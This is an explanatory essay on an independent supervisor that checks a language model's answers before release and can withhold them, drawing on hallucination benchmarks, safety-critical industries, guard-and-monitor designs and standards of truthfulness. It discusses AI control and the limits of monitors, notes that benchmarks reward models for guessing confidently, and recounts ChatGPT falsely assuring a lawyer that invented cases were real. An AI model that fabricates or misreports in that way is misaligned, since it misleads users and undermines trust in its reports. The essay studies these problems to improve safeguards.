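# An Independent Supervisor for Language Models: What It Would Have to Check, Hold Back and Answer For

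## The proposal for a supervisor above the language model

A language model learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Banks, insurers, hospitals and law firms give customers and staff access to such models, and some of the output is false. A supervisor is a separate system that checks each of the model's answers before the reader sees it and has the authority to withhold it. Safety engineers call this control, which prevents a failure, as distinct from oversight, which governs a system or reviews it afterwards. Charles Yeomans, an American software executive, set out five requirements for such a supervisor in July 2026.

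An invented case illustrates the supervisor's task. A home insurance customer has a burst pipe and asks the insurer's chatbot what to do. In the same friendly, confident tone throughout, the chatbot answers that the policy covers burst pipes, that the customer has 30 days to file a claim, that the insurer will pay the plumber today, and that no professional needs to look at the damage. The first statement is true, but the second is false because the policy allows 14 days. The third is a promise the chatbot has no power to make, and the fourth is advice with no source.

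### How a fluent answer comes to be false

A language model writes in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Ghost in the Machine is a Compulsive Liar* explains that the probabilities come from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system is good at guessing the next word. Recent models also write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before the visible answer, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes to further training by trial and reward. This reasoning catches many mistakes, but the model produces it piece by piece in the same way.

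That procedure does not require the model to look anything up. If many insurance documents mention a 30-day deadline, "30 days" is a likely continuation whether or not this customer's policy contains it. The grammar and tone are equally good either way, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the sentence is true. A web search or a copy of the policy gives the model better text to work from, but the model can still misstate that text.

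The way developers score their models adds to the problem. Most scoreboards count right answers and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses outranks a careful one, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. (A "hallucination" is a plausible but unsupported statement.) On one test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, while its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also names accuracy-only testing as a likely cause of unreliable answers.

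Obscure facts pose the greatest risk of a wrong answer. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about artworks and research papers that were either invented or real but little known. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items and answer wrongly about the obscure ones. The researchers guess that the training text contains enough about a little-known item to prompt an answer, but not enough to make it correct. An insurer's own filing deadline may well be such a fact.

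### Rates of false statements in 2026

A language model's error rate depends on how hard the questions are, whether the model can search, and whether the tester counts false statements or unsupported ones.

Language models have become much better at hard recall questions over the past year. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives a model one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for declining. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By December 2026, the leader in the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly. The company had removed questions that had become too easy from this version.

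The same benchmark publishes an easily misread "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4%. Fable 5.2's scores imply a rate of more than half, although it answers more questions correctly than any other model. A model can get a low rate by often declining to answer, however little it knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

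Conversations about professional matters are closer to the insurer's case, and the results there are worse. Fan and colleagues asked the models of early 2026 questions about law, medical guidelines, research and programming, with two follow-ups each, and required a citation for every factual claim outside programming. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, failed an average of 30% of the time. Without search, the same model failed 60% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning failed 54% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The test was deliberately hard, and it measured groundedness, meaning whether a cited source supports a claim, so some of the failed claims may have been true. On the research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 39% to 7%, but 30% of its claims still included something the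 cited source did not support.

Error rates are much lower in everyday use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from August 2025, reports that 4.5% of claims by gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. Answers from gpt-5-thinking contained about seven correct claims each, so this is about one incorrect claim for every three answers, though only 4.8% of answers had a major error. For the later GPT-5.2 Thinking, AIgazine reports OpenAI's figures as 0.8% of claims incorrect and 5.8% of answers with a major error. The two sets of figures cannot be read as a trend, because the later comparison gives gpt-5-thinking itself a major-error rate of 7.3% instead of 4.8%. Claimer's *Public evidence library* also records an OpenAI result in which GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on prompts in medicine,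 law and finance, but this relative figure does not show how often the model still makes false claims.

Some kinds of fabrication have barely declined. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how often five models recommended software packages that do not exist. These made up 3.6% to 5.0% of all packages mentioned, depending on the model, and the lowest rate was nearly the same as that of the best model in 2024.

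Many arguments for supervision still cite two outdated legal studies from 2024. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the first found hallucination rates on questions about federal court cases ranging from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2; Yeomans gives the range as 69 to 88%. The second, *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, found false or unsupported material in 17 to 33% of responses from commercial legal research tools, whose makers had promised "hallucination-free" citations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with that result because the products tested appear to be older versions. Models have improved greatly since, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that invented material was still appearing in prominent law firms' court filings in April 2026.

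### Yeomans's five requirements

Yeomans made the case for a supervisor above language models in *Every Powerful System Has a Supervisor. AI Doesn't. Should It?*, an essay published by RTInsights on July 31, 2026. He argues that language models lack the independent supervision that aviation, surgery, nuclear power and banking all have.

His first requirement is that the supervisor have a different architecture. It cannot be another language model, because two models that learned from much the same internet text will make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Ten models can then all vote for the same wrong answer, which raises confidence without raising accuracy. This claim can be tested, and not all the evidence supports it. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models about his own life and found that leading models, used as judges, were good at identifying statements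 known to be false, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.93 out of 1.

Second, the supervisor needs its own lasting record of what is true, separate from the model's current output. Third, it must have the authority to withhold answers. When an answer fails a check, the supervisor does not pass it on, and it may not repair the answer by asking the same model again.

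The fourth requirement is that the supervisor must learn continuously, in the place where people do the work. A supervisor that needs retraining whenever the world changes is, in Yeomans's words, "permanently six months behind", and one in a distant data centre adds delay and depends on the connection. The fifth is auditability, which means the supervisor must be able to explain why it accepted or rejected an output in a way a human investigator can follow after a failure.

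The fourth requirement looks the weakest of the five. When the insurer changes its deadline, a new version of the document supplies the change without any learning. A record that also changes through use would be harder to audit, since an investigator would have to reconstruct what it contained on the day of the mistake. Yeomans describes no working system that meets all five requirements and gives no measurements of one.

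### The laboratories and Atombeam

Yeomans thinks the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms base their products, are "the least likely to solve it". Customers pay them for fluency, and a supervisor that sometimes refuses to answer looks like a worse product. He adds that their engineers tend to think a better language model will fix any problem with language models.

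OpenAI's practice narrows Yeomans's claim. Alongside GPT-6 Astra, the company runs classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds, and it monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Evidently, a laboratory will pay for a separate layer of checks. However, these checks are for misuse and for the model acting against its instructions, not for factual errors such as a wrong filing deadline. They are also not independent, because OpenAI runs them itself. It is still plausible, as Yeomans claims, that laboratories have little incentive to build an independent check on whether ordinary answers are true.

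Yeomans has a commercial interest in the field. He is chief executive and co-founder of Atombeam, a California company. Its product on sale, Neurpac, shrinks the data that sensors and other machines transmit, typically by 75%, so that a satellite or mobile link can carry more of it. In an offering circular filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in January, Atombeam (2026) listed its customers as the US Air Force and Space Force. Atombeam's *Form C-AR*, its annual report for 2025, shows revenue of $493,261 and a net loss of $13.2 million. A second product, for compressing images, is in development, and neither product is a supervisor for language models.

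A third project, Atombeam's Persistent Cognitive Machine, comes closer. A press release two weeks before the essay described it as a new AI architecture with continuous learning and "real memory", light enough to run on chips and devices (Atombeam, 2026). These features resemble the second and fourth requirements, and in an undated article for the Cloud Awards Yeomans presents the company's learning system as an alternative to today's models. Atombeam's *Fastest StartEngine Raise to Reach $20M* instead pitches the machine to investors as a companion, "like a close friend". The circular calls it "an exploratory research project" that may never become a product, but lists it as the largest planned use of the money raised. The design in the circular is also built partly on language models, so as a supervisor it would have trouble meeting Yeomans's own first requirement. None of this refutes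 his argument, but readers should know that his company is developing technology with some of the features he calls essential.

### What separates a supervisor from other safeguards

Training a better model makes the chatbot less likely to write "30 days", but whatever the model produces still goes straight to the customer, including "30 days" when the chatbot does write it.

A model that checks its own answer relies on the same statistics that produced it, so whatever made "30 days" likely in the answer also makes it likely in the review. Yeomans gives the example of the first lawyer whom a court sanctioned over invented citations. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT said they were.

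A guardrail is any filter or check around a model, whether or not it is independent of the model. One common kind blocks abusive language or account numbers. It would let the burst-pipe answer through, because nothing in that answer is offensive or secret. A supervisor is a guardrail that is separate from the generator (the model whose output it checks), compares the generator's statements with its own record, and can refuse to release them.

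Norm AI already sells a compliance product with a similar name, *Supervisory AI*, which evaluates each output against laws, regulations and the client firm's own rules. It can halt an interaction, modify the text, add a required disclosure, or verify the output against regulatory sources, and it keeps an audit trail. Norm AI treats hallucination detection and output filtering as jobs for other tools. Its product therefore mainly checks whether a statement is lawful, while Yeomans's proposal is mainly concerned with whether it is true. The insurer would need both checks, because the promise to pay the plumber is mainly a question of authority and the deadline is a question of fact. The product can also run afterwards as surveillance, when it is too late to block or change an output.

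### The stages of supervision

For the burst-pipe answer, a supervisor would work through six stages.

1. Intercept. The supervisor receives the chatbot's draft before the customer does. Many chatbots display words as they generate them, and once a sentence has reached the screen nobody can recall it.

2. Split into claims. The supervisor divides the draft into statements that it can check one at a time. Here there are four, and a single verdict on the whole answer would lose the fact that one of them is true.

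3. Check. The supervisor compares each claim with its reference record, the documents, databases and rules that it treats as established. The wording of the insurance policy settles the first two claims. The third calls for a list of what the chatbot may promise, and for the fourth the supervisor finds nothing. Fan and colleagues built an automated judge that does similar work for their benchmark: it searches the web in up to five rounds for each claim, then decides separately whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to extract and judge some 120 claims by hand, too slow for a customer who is waiting. The judge is itself a language model, which Yeomans would not allow.

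4. Decide. The supervisor applies the deployer's rules to the results, the deployer being the organisation that puts the model in front of users, here the insurer. A failed check does not settle the matter alone. An unsupported pleasantry costs nobody anything, while a wrong deadline can cost the customer the claim.

5. Hold or release. To hold an answer is to keep it from the reader until a further check, a correction or a person clears it. The supervisor could hold all four statements, or release the first and hold the rest, which would leave the customer with a true answer and no deadline at all.

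6. Record. The supervisor stores the draft, the claims, the version of the insurance policy it consulted, the result of each check and the decision. If the customer files on day 20 and the insurer refuses to pay, an investigator can then establish whether the supervisor missed the error, consulted an outdated document, or caught the error and released the answer anyway.

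## What supervision means in aviation, nuclear power, surgery and banking

Yeomans bases his case on four supervisors that people already trust: air traffic controllers, the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, surgical checks and bank risk officers. Each measures something, compares it with a limit and has some power to intervene. How much an intervention can achieve depends on whether the system has a safe state, meaning a condition someone can put it in at any time without causing harm.

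| Supervisor | Measured quantity | Limit | Power to intervene | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Distance between aircraft | Usually 3 to 5 miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically | Tell a pilot to turn, climb, descend or wait | Only on the ground |
| Reactor shutdown system | Reactor power, temperature, pressure | Values that engineers fix in advance | Stop the chain reaction | Shutdown, if cooling continues |
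| Surgical checklist | Items the team has confirmed | Every item | Pause the operation | Before the first incision |
| Bank risk officer | Estimated possible loss | A sum the bank sets | Refuse a trade or have a position reduced | Refusing a new trade; none for positions already held |

### Air traffic control

A standing order from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets how far apart controllers must keep aircraft. For one type of radar display, it requires 5 miles between aircraft below 60,000 feet and 10 miles above that (FAA, 2014). It allows 3 miles under listed conditions, such as flying within 40 miles of the radar antenna. Controllers can instead separate aircraft by height, and the standard is 1,000 feet, according to Flying magazine. The pilot still flies the aircraft and may depart from an instruction in an emergency. An aircraft cannot simply stop in midair, so a controller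 who rules out one path has to find the pilot another.

Yeomans correctly says that two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956 and that Congress created the FAA within two years. The collision killed all 128 people aboard, and the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls it a "major factor" in the 1958 creation of the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was first named.

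But air traffic control already existed in 1956. According to the FAA (2022), traffic had more than doubled since the war, while the government had done little to expand the system's capacity. Controllers had no ground radar to track the two aircraft (National Parks Traveler, 2014). A controller in Salt Lake City had information suggesting that the flights might meet, but Design World reports that he had no duty to warn either crew, because pilots in uncontrolled airspace were solely responsible for avoiding each other. The collision therefore shows what happens when a supervisor lacks a measurement and has no duty to act, and is poor evidence of what happens without a supervisor.

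### Reactors, operating theatres and trading desks

Of the four fields, nuclear power has the closest equivalent to an automatic supervisor, the reactor's shutdown system. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as the last of three layers. An ordinary control system runs the plant. A limitation system intervenes when the plant drifts, keeping it within a safe range while it continues to operate. The shutdown system acts only when a safety value passes its limit, and it alone has to meet the plant's full safety target. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, less frequent. A chatbot's equivalent of the limitation system would be a correction or a narrower answer, tried before a refusal.

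Even here, shutting down is safe only if cooling continues. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat, and the tsunami then cut the power that the cooling systems needed.

Yeomans also claims that people built all these supervisors only after a disaster, and that nuclear power adopted "true defense in depth" only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. That is wrong about shutdown systems. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had emergency rods to stop the reaction, and US design rules from 1971 called for a protection system separate from the one that runs the plant.

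Surgery is an even weaker model of independent supervision. The World Health Organization's checklist has the operating team stop at three points and confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The team is checking its own work, so any benefit comes from the pause and the fixed list.

Studies disagree about how much the checklist helps. Yeomans reports that deaths fell by nearly half when eight hospitals tried it, and the 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues did find a fall from 1.5% to 0.8%. That study compared the same hospitals before and after, with no control group, so other changes may have contributed. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had pressed hospitals to adopt checklists and report their use. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain.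 Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate, so they had fewer deaths to prevent. It is also easier to require a completed form than a real conversation, and a supervisor that a regulator makes compulsory could likewise become a formality.

Bank risk officers compare estimated risk with a limit, but the limit doesn't restrain anyone who can change how the estimate is made. A common measure is value at risk, a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. A US Senate inquiry found that when JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model in January 2012, the measured risk in one of its offices fell by half. That office's trades went on to lose about $6 billion.

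### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation, the field Yeomans relies on most, partly allows self-certification, although he writes that there is a reason "we do not let powerful systems certify themselves". The regulator, the FAA, authorises employees of aircraft makers to do much of the certification work on its behalf, and it did so for Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

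Bloomfield and Rushby list the MCAS crashes among accidents in which parts can work as specified and still combine to cause a disaster. Checking the software against its specification might not have caught such a fault, because the specification itself may be wrong. Someone outside Boeing had to question the design, and they needed to know what the design was to do so. A supervisor's formal independence is of little use if it depends on the company it supervises for information.

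### Control and oversight

An air traffic controller who turns an aircraft away from another exercises control, while a regulator who certifies a design or investigates a crash exercises oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws this distinction. It notes that oversight can detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid them, but oversight meant to prevent a failure needs some means of control.

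Manheim and Homewood's main condition for control is that there must be either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time what is allowed. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for any person to supervise, so engineers control it entirely by limits set beforehand. They can do this because they know the system and the situations it will encounter. Air traffic control combines fixed distances between aircraft with human judgment. Manheim and Homewood hold that where a system has neither, meaningful supervision may be impossible, and the deployer has to show otherwise for each risk.

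Whether supervision of a bank or a chatbot is control or oversight depends on when it happens. A risk officer who must approve a trade exercises control, while one who reviews the day's trades in the evening exercises oversight. Oversight may be enough when the damage can be reversed, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent payment. The customer with the burst pipe has 14 days to claim under the policy, so a correction on day 10 would still leave time to claim, but one on day 20 would be too late.

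Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure when nothing better is available. Suppose a supervisor checks 90% of an insurer's answers, detects 80% of the errors in them and deals properly with 95% of those it detects. It would prevent about 68% of all errors, assuming they are spread evenly across the answers. In the 1956 Grand Canyon mid-air collision, coverage was close to zero, so a more alert controller would have made no difference.

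### A capable controller and a simple guard

Engineers' standard way to use a powerful component they cannot fully trust is to place a simpler one beside it that can overrule it. They do this because testing has limits. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running as long again without failing. Showing by tests alone that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. Engineers therefore also rely on understanding how a system works. Nobody yet understands a large neural network in enough detail for this, but engineers can understand the simpler component, a small conventional program called a guard or monitor.

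Suppose an AI flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if it crosses the boundary. Neither system uses AI. The safety argument then depends only on these two systems, however complicated the AI is.

This works because the guard can reliably determine the aircraft's position on its own. A self-driving car is harder to guard. Calculating whether the car will hit an object is easy, but the guard must first detect the object, which usually takes machine learning. If the guard and the car share one picture of the road and a pedestrian is missing from it, the guard can't protect that pedestrian. A simple emergency brake with its own radar avoids this problem, but it intervenes crudely and covers only a narrow range of hazards.

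For general-purpose language models, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that guards enforcing general rules cannot give assurance, meaning a justified claim that failures will stay below a stated rate. A guard would have to understand the situation in which the model's words will be used. A request to rewrite a passage might come from someone writing in a second language or from a student trying to plagiarise, and the text can look the same. They are more hopeful about systems with one specific job, whose hazards a developer can list. They still recommend external checks for language models and expect them to give modest protection.

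### The Grounded Observer

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, carry the guard over from robotics to conversation. In their design, the Grounded Observer, a base model proposes a reply and a separate observer decides whether the reply may go out. Their formal version treats a conversation as a series of states. If the present state is s, the reply is a, and ξ stands for everything unpredictable, including what the user does next, then some function f gives the next state. The allowed replies are those that keep the conversation inside a safe set S whatever happens:

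A(s) = { a : f(s, a, ξ) ∈ S for every possible ξ }

Engineers can write down f and S for an aircraft and a boundary, but nobody can do so for a conversation. The observer instead scores features such as tone or length, each with a threshold and a tolerance. In one of the paper's examples, a reply to a frustrated user must score at least 0.50 for empathy, and a reply scores 0.47, which is 0.03 too low. If the tolerance is 0.05, the observer releases the reply and advises the model to do better next time, but if it is 0.01, the observer rejects the reply. A rejected reply is either sent back for rewriting or replaced with a prepared fallback.

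The 2026 paper describes three uses of the design and leaves the results to earlier publications. The small-talk results come from *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024), which used GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. When told to make casual conversation, GPT-3.5 tended to lecture and offer help, and the models the researchers tested grew wordier as a conversation went on. In 50 typed conversations, the observer flagged 106 of 250 replies (42.4%) but let them through with advice for the next turn, and it sent back another 14 (5.6%) for rewriting. Raters found the supervised replies shorter, less specific, more positive and more coherent than those of the model alone. In a separate comparison, 100 people who watched videos of a robot using each version scored the supervised one between 1.0 and 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales for qualities such as naturalness.

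These results show that an outside check can change a model's manner during a conversation, which the opening instructions had failed to do. They show little about supervision in Yeomans's sense. The observer was also a copy of GPT, though it worked from measured features instead of the full reply. It corrected replies by prompting the same model again, which Yeomans rules out. To save time, it forced a rewrite only sometimes, partly at random, and allowed at most three attempts. The raters judged the replies largely on the qualities the observer was built to adjust, and nobody checked whether the replies were true. Ramnauth and colleagues say that their three cases do not show that the design is better than the alternatives.

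The other two uses are more relevant to stopping. A robot that coached autistic adults at home skipped its session when it detected several people in conversation, and the researchers found that the most important safety behaviour was often to do nothing. In a school room for distressed children, a robot's silence could calm a child, but a late reply could seem dismissive and worsen the distress. Whether silence was a safe state depended on the child's condition at that moment, which the robot could only estimate.

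### What language lacks

No instrument measures the truth of a sentence the way radar measures the distance between two aircraft. A supervisor can score how well a document supports a statement, but the score is a model's estimate, like a bank's value at risk, and it can be wrong without anyone noticing. There is also no fixed limit that suits every statement. A five-mile separation limit applies equally to every pair of aircraft under the same rule, but the harm from a wrong date depends on what the date is for. Withholding a statement can also cause harm, because a customer who hears nothing about the deadline may miss it.

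Checking some statements is much more like checking an aircraft against its boundary. The policy allows 14 days and the chatbot wrote 30, and a few lines of ordinary code can compare the two numbers. The insurer could build this kind of guard for deadlines, prices and payment limits. Extracting the number from the sentence is harder. If the chatbot writes "you have until the end of next month", something has to work out what period that means and which deadline it refers to before the guard can compare it with the policy. As with the self-driving car, the rule is simple enough to trust, but the guard may need a language model to interpret the sentence.

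## What counts as an unacceptable output

A supervisor cannot check an answer until someone has written a policy defining which outputs the supervisor must not release. For the insurer, a policy of releasing only true statements would cover only part of the burst-pipe answer. The chatbot's promise that the insurer will pay the plumber today is not yet true or false. Even if a member of staff approves the payment this afternoon and the promise comes true, the chatbot had no authority to make it. Misleading advice can also make a company liable, according to IAPP's *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*.

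### Kinds of utterance

Philosophers of language sort utterances by what a speaker does with them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, apply a standard classification to chatbots and give each kind its own test:

- An assertion describes the world and is true or false.
- A directive, such as advice or an order, tries to get the listener to act. It is a good one if the action leads to an end that the listener has reason to pursue.
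- A commissive, such as a promise, commits the speaker to a future action. The test is whether the speaker keeps it.
- A performative changes something because the right person says it, as when a head of state declares war.
- An expressive, such as an apology, conveys a state of mind, which a chatbot may not have.

They conclude that no "single evaluative yardstick" is likely to work for everything a chatbot says. The insurer's four sentences already need three.

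| Sentence | Kind | What the supervisor must establish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers burst pipes | Factual claim | What the policy covers | True |
| The customer has 30 days to file | Factual claim | The deadline in the policy | False: 14 days |
| The insurer will pay the plumber today | Promise | Whether the chatbot may commit the insurer to pay | Unauthorised |
| No professional needs to look at the damage | Advice worded as fact | Whether the advice suits this house | Unsuitable: the chatbot knows nothing about the damage |

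The fourth sentence is the easiest to misclassify. It is phrased as a factual claim, but the customer will take it as advice not to call anyone. A supervisor that treated it as a factual claim would look for a supporting source, and might find a web page where someone who has never seen this customer's ceiling explains that small leaks rarely need a plumber.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's test for promises comes too late for a supervisor, which has to decide before a promised payment is due. A similar test in *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) has the same problem. It suggests that a standard could count a commitment as false if nobody carries it out, unless something unpredictable intervened. The supervisor can instead check at once whether the chatbot is authorised to make the promise, using a list of permitted promises. The same list would cover performatives. Kasirzadeh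 and Gabriel advised chatbots to avoid these in most contexts, because chatbots lack the authority to make them effective. But if an insurer connects a chatbot to its claims system, "your claim is approved" may be an announcement that the insurer has to honour.

Some false sentences break no rule. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) distinguishes assertion from acts such as quoting, reciting and playing a part, in which the speaker does not present the content as their own claim. If the customer asks for a sample claim letter, the chatbot can write "I found the leak on Monday" without misinforming anyone. Evans and colleagues would allow fiction as long as the system announces it, but say the announcement would not normally excuse a falsehood a week later. A supervisor that receives sentences one at a time would miss the announcement, so it also needs the surrounding conversation.

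True sentences can also mislead. If the policy excludes pipes that burst while a house stands empty, "The policy covers burst pipes" is a fair summary for most customers but misleads somebody just back from two months abroad. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, count such incompleteness as a form of "careless speech", their term for authoritative-sounding answers that lack appropriate care for truth. To catch an omission, the supervisor would have to start from the policy document and look for conditions that the answer leaves out. Splitting the answer into claims would not reveal these conditions, because they are not among the claims.

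### Truth and negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues offer the most developed case for truth as the main standard. They distinguish it from honesty. If S is any statement, then:

Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.

Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.

Evans and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on honesty alone, though it may look fairer because we usually forgive people who sincerely believe what they say. It is unclear what it means for a language model to believe something, so a tester would struggle to prove a violation. A training process that rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood could produce a system that believes the falsehood. And when several AI components produce an answer together, the answer may be false without any one component contradicting its own beliefs, as when a company spokesperson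 sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be false. Testing for truthfulness only requires comparing the statement with the world. Both definitions have a loophole, since a system that never states anything satisfies them.

Because the truth is not always known, Evans and colleagues weaken the standard in two ways. First, they replace falsehoods with suspected falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood varies with the subject and with how confidently the system speaks, so even a statement that is probably true can be unacceptable. Second, they penalise only negligent cases, in which an AI system could feasibly have recognised the problem, regardless of why the system made the statement. Feasibility depends on what information the system had, how well current AI understands the topic, and how strict the field's standards of evidence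 are.

The 30-day deadline is a negligent falsehood if the chatbot had access to the customer's policy. If the insurer had loaded last year's policy instead, the chatbot had no way to detect the error, and Evans and colleagues would hold the insurer responsible for supplying misleading information. That distinction helps assign blame afterwards, but a supervisor should hold back suspected falsehoods whether or not they are negligent, because the customer misses the deadline in both cases.

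### Groundedness, confidence and care

A groundedness standard requires a named source to support a claim, so it rules out lucky guesses that a truth standard would allow. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells someone a meeting is at 3 PM without access to a calendar. Asserting something implies being in a position to know it, so the model has done something wrong even if the time is correct. Groundedness is also easier to check than truth, because the checker needs only the claim and the source. However, a grounded claim can still be wrong if, for example, it repeats a deadline from an outdated policy document.

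A third standard is calibrated confidence. For example, about 80% of the statements a system makes with 80% confidence should be true. Evans and colleagues rely on this standard for questions that experts have not settled, such as how minimum wages affect employment. They would consider an unqualified statement either way negligent, but would accept a hedged one that mentions the disagreement. They would even let a system suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

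Developers may bury every answer in caveats, as companies do with terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect this to irritate users and drive them to other systems. But an insurer's customers cannot easily switch chatbots, and the insurer benefits from caveats if they reduce its liability. Hedging also does little for someone who needs a definite answer. "You probably have about 30 days, but please check your policy" is less confident than the original answer but could still lead the customer to lose the claim. When the answer is in a document the chatbot can read, the policy on unacceptable outputs should require the chatbot to give it.

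The standard that best fits the advice about the damage is professional care, meaning what a competent person in that job would have done, including what they would have found out first. A loss adjuster would ask where the water went and whether it reached any wiring before telling a customer not to call anybody. The chatbot's advice was faulty because it didn't ask first, and comparing the finished sentence with a source would not reveal that.

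The law has not clearly extended this standard to chatbots. Wachter and colleagues point out that EU law regulates medical websites to some extent and medical professionals more closely, while a medical language model resembles both, since it draws on general texts as a website does but gives personal, persuasive answers as a doctor does. In a 2024 survey of EU law, they found few duties to tell the truth, and most applied only to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. They propose a new legal duty on model providers to minimise careless speech. It would apply to answers that an average user would reasonably take as factual, and would cover faults such as fabrications, missing signs of uncertainty, references that do not support the text, and reliance on a single school of thought.

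The closest precedent found is a German case about Google's autocomplete function, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice found that this infringed his rights, even though the suggestions only reflected what other people had searched for, because users expect suggested terms to have some real connection to the person. But the court required Google to act only after it had been told of the problem. A supervisor that checks every answer in advance would go well beyond that requirement.

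### The censorship objection

If a central body decides which statements machines may make, it can suppress true ones. Evans and colleagues take this objection seriously and compare the worst case to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. A government could appoint judges who are sympathetic to it. Early mistakes could also become hard to correct, especially if the body follows its own precedents or relies on AI systems it has already approved. Controls on what machines say might eventually spread to what people say.

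Their main reply is that the standard should target egregious falsehoods and leave room for dissent. A system could state almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, such as a warning that the official judges would probably call it false. They treat a ban on an opinion even with caveats as a warning sign. They also want judges to reconsider rulings as evidence changes, and they suggest several judging bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia, although more bodies make it more likely that one is captured. Wachter and colleagues likewise hold that no entity, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth. The duty they propose concerns procedure: how a provider investigates and justifies claims, how diverse its sources are, and whether the public takes part in contested decisions.

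These replies work better for public controversies than for individual answers. A supervisor can't use a requirement for diverse sources to decide whether to release a particular sentence. The objection has little force against a supervisor that checks a filing deadline, since the insurer set the deadline and nobody disputes it, but it applies again when the policy's wording is ambiguous. Suppose the policy covers "sudden" leaks, and the customer's pipe dripped for a day before it burst. A supervisor that enforces the insurer's reading would hold back an answer telling the customer that the claim might succeed. The insurer would then control what its customer learns about a dispute between them, so it matters who writes the supervisor's rules. A better rule for such clauses would require the chatbot to say that the wording is open to interpretation.

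### When a perfect guard can exist

Agreeing on a policy does not settle whether any program could enforce it without mistakes. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a precise answer under one strong assumption.

In their model, a generator takes a prompt and a random seed and produces a string, a finite sequence of characters. The generator is "full" if every string is the output of some prompt and seed. A policy is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output and always returns "block" or "pass". An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

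A policy is decidable if there is an algorithm that takes any string, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the string is forbidden. The theorem is that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it on each output and block the output whenever the answer is yes, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists, and let w be any string.

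1. Run the generator on every combination of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it produces w. The search must end, because a full generator can produce every string.
2. Give the guard w together with the prompt that produced it.
3. Read off the verdict. The guard is exact, so "block" means that w is forbidden and "pass" means that it is permitted.

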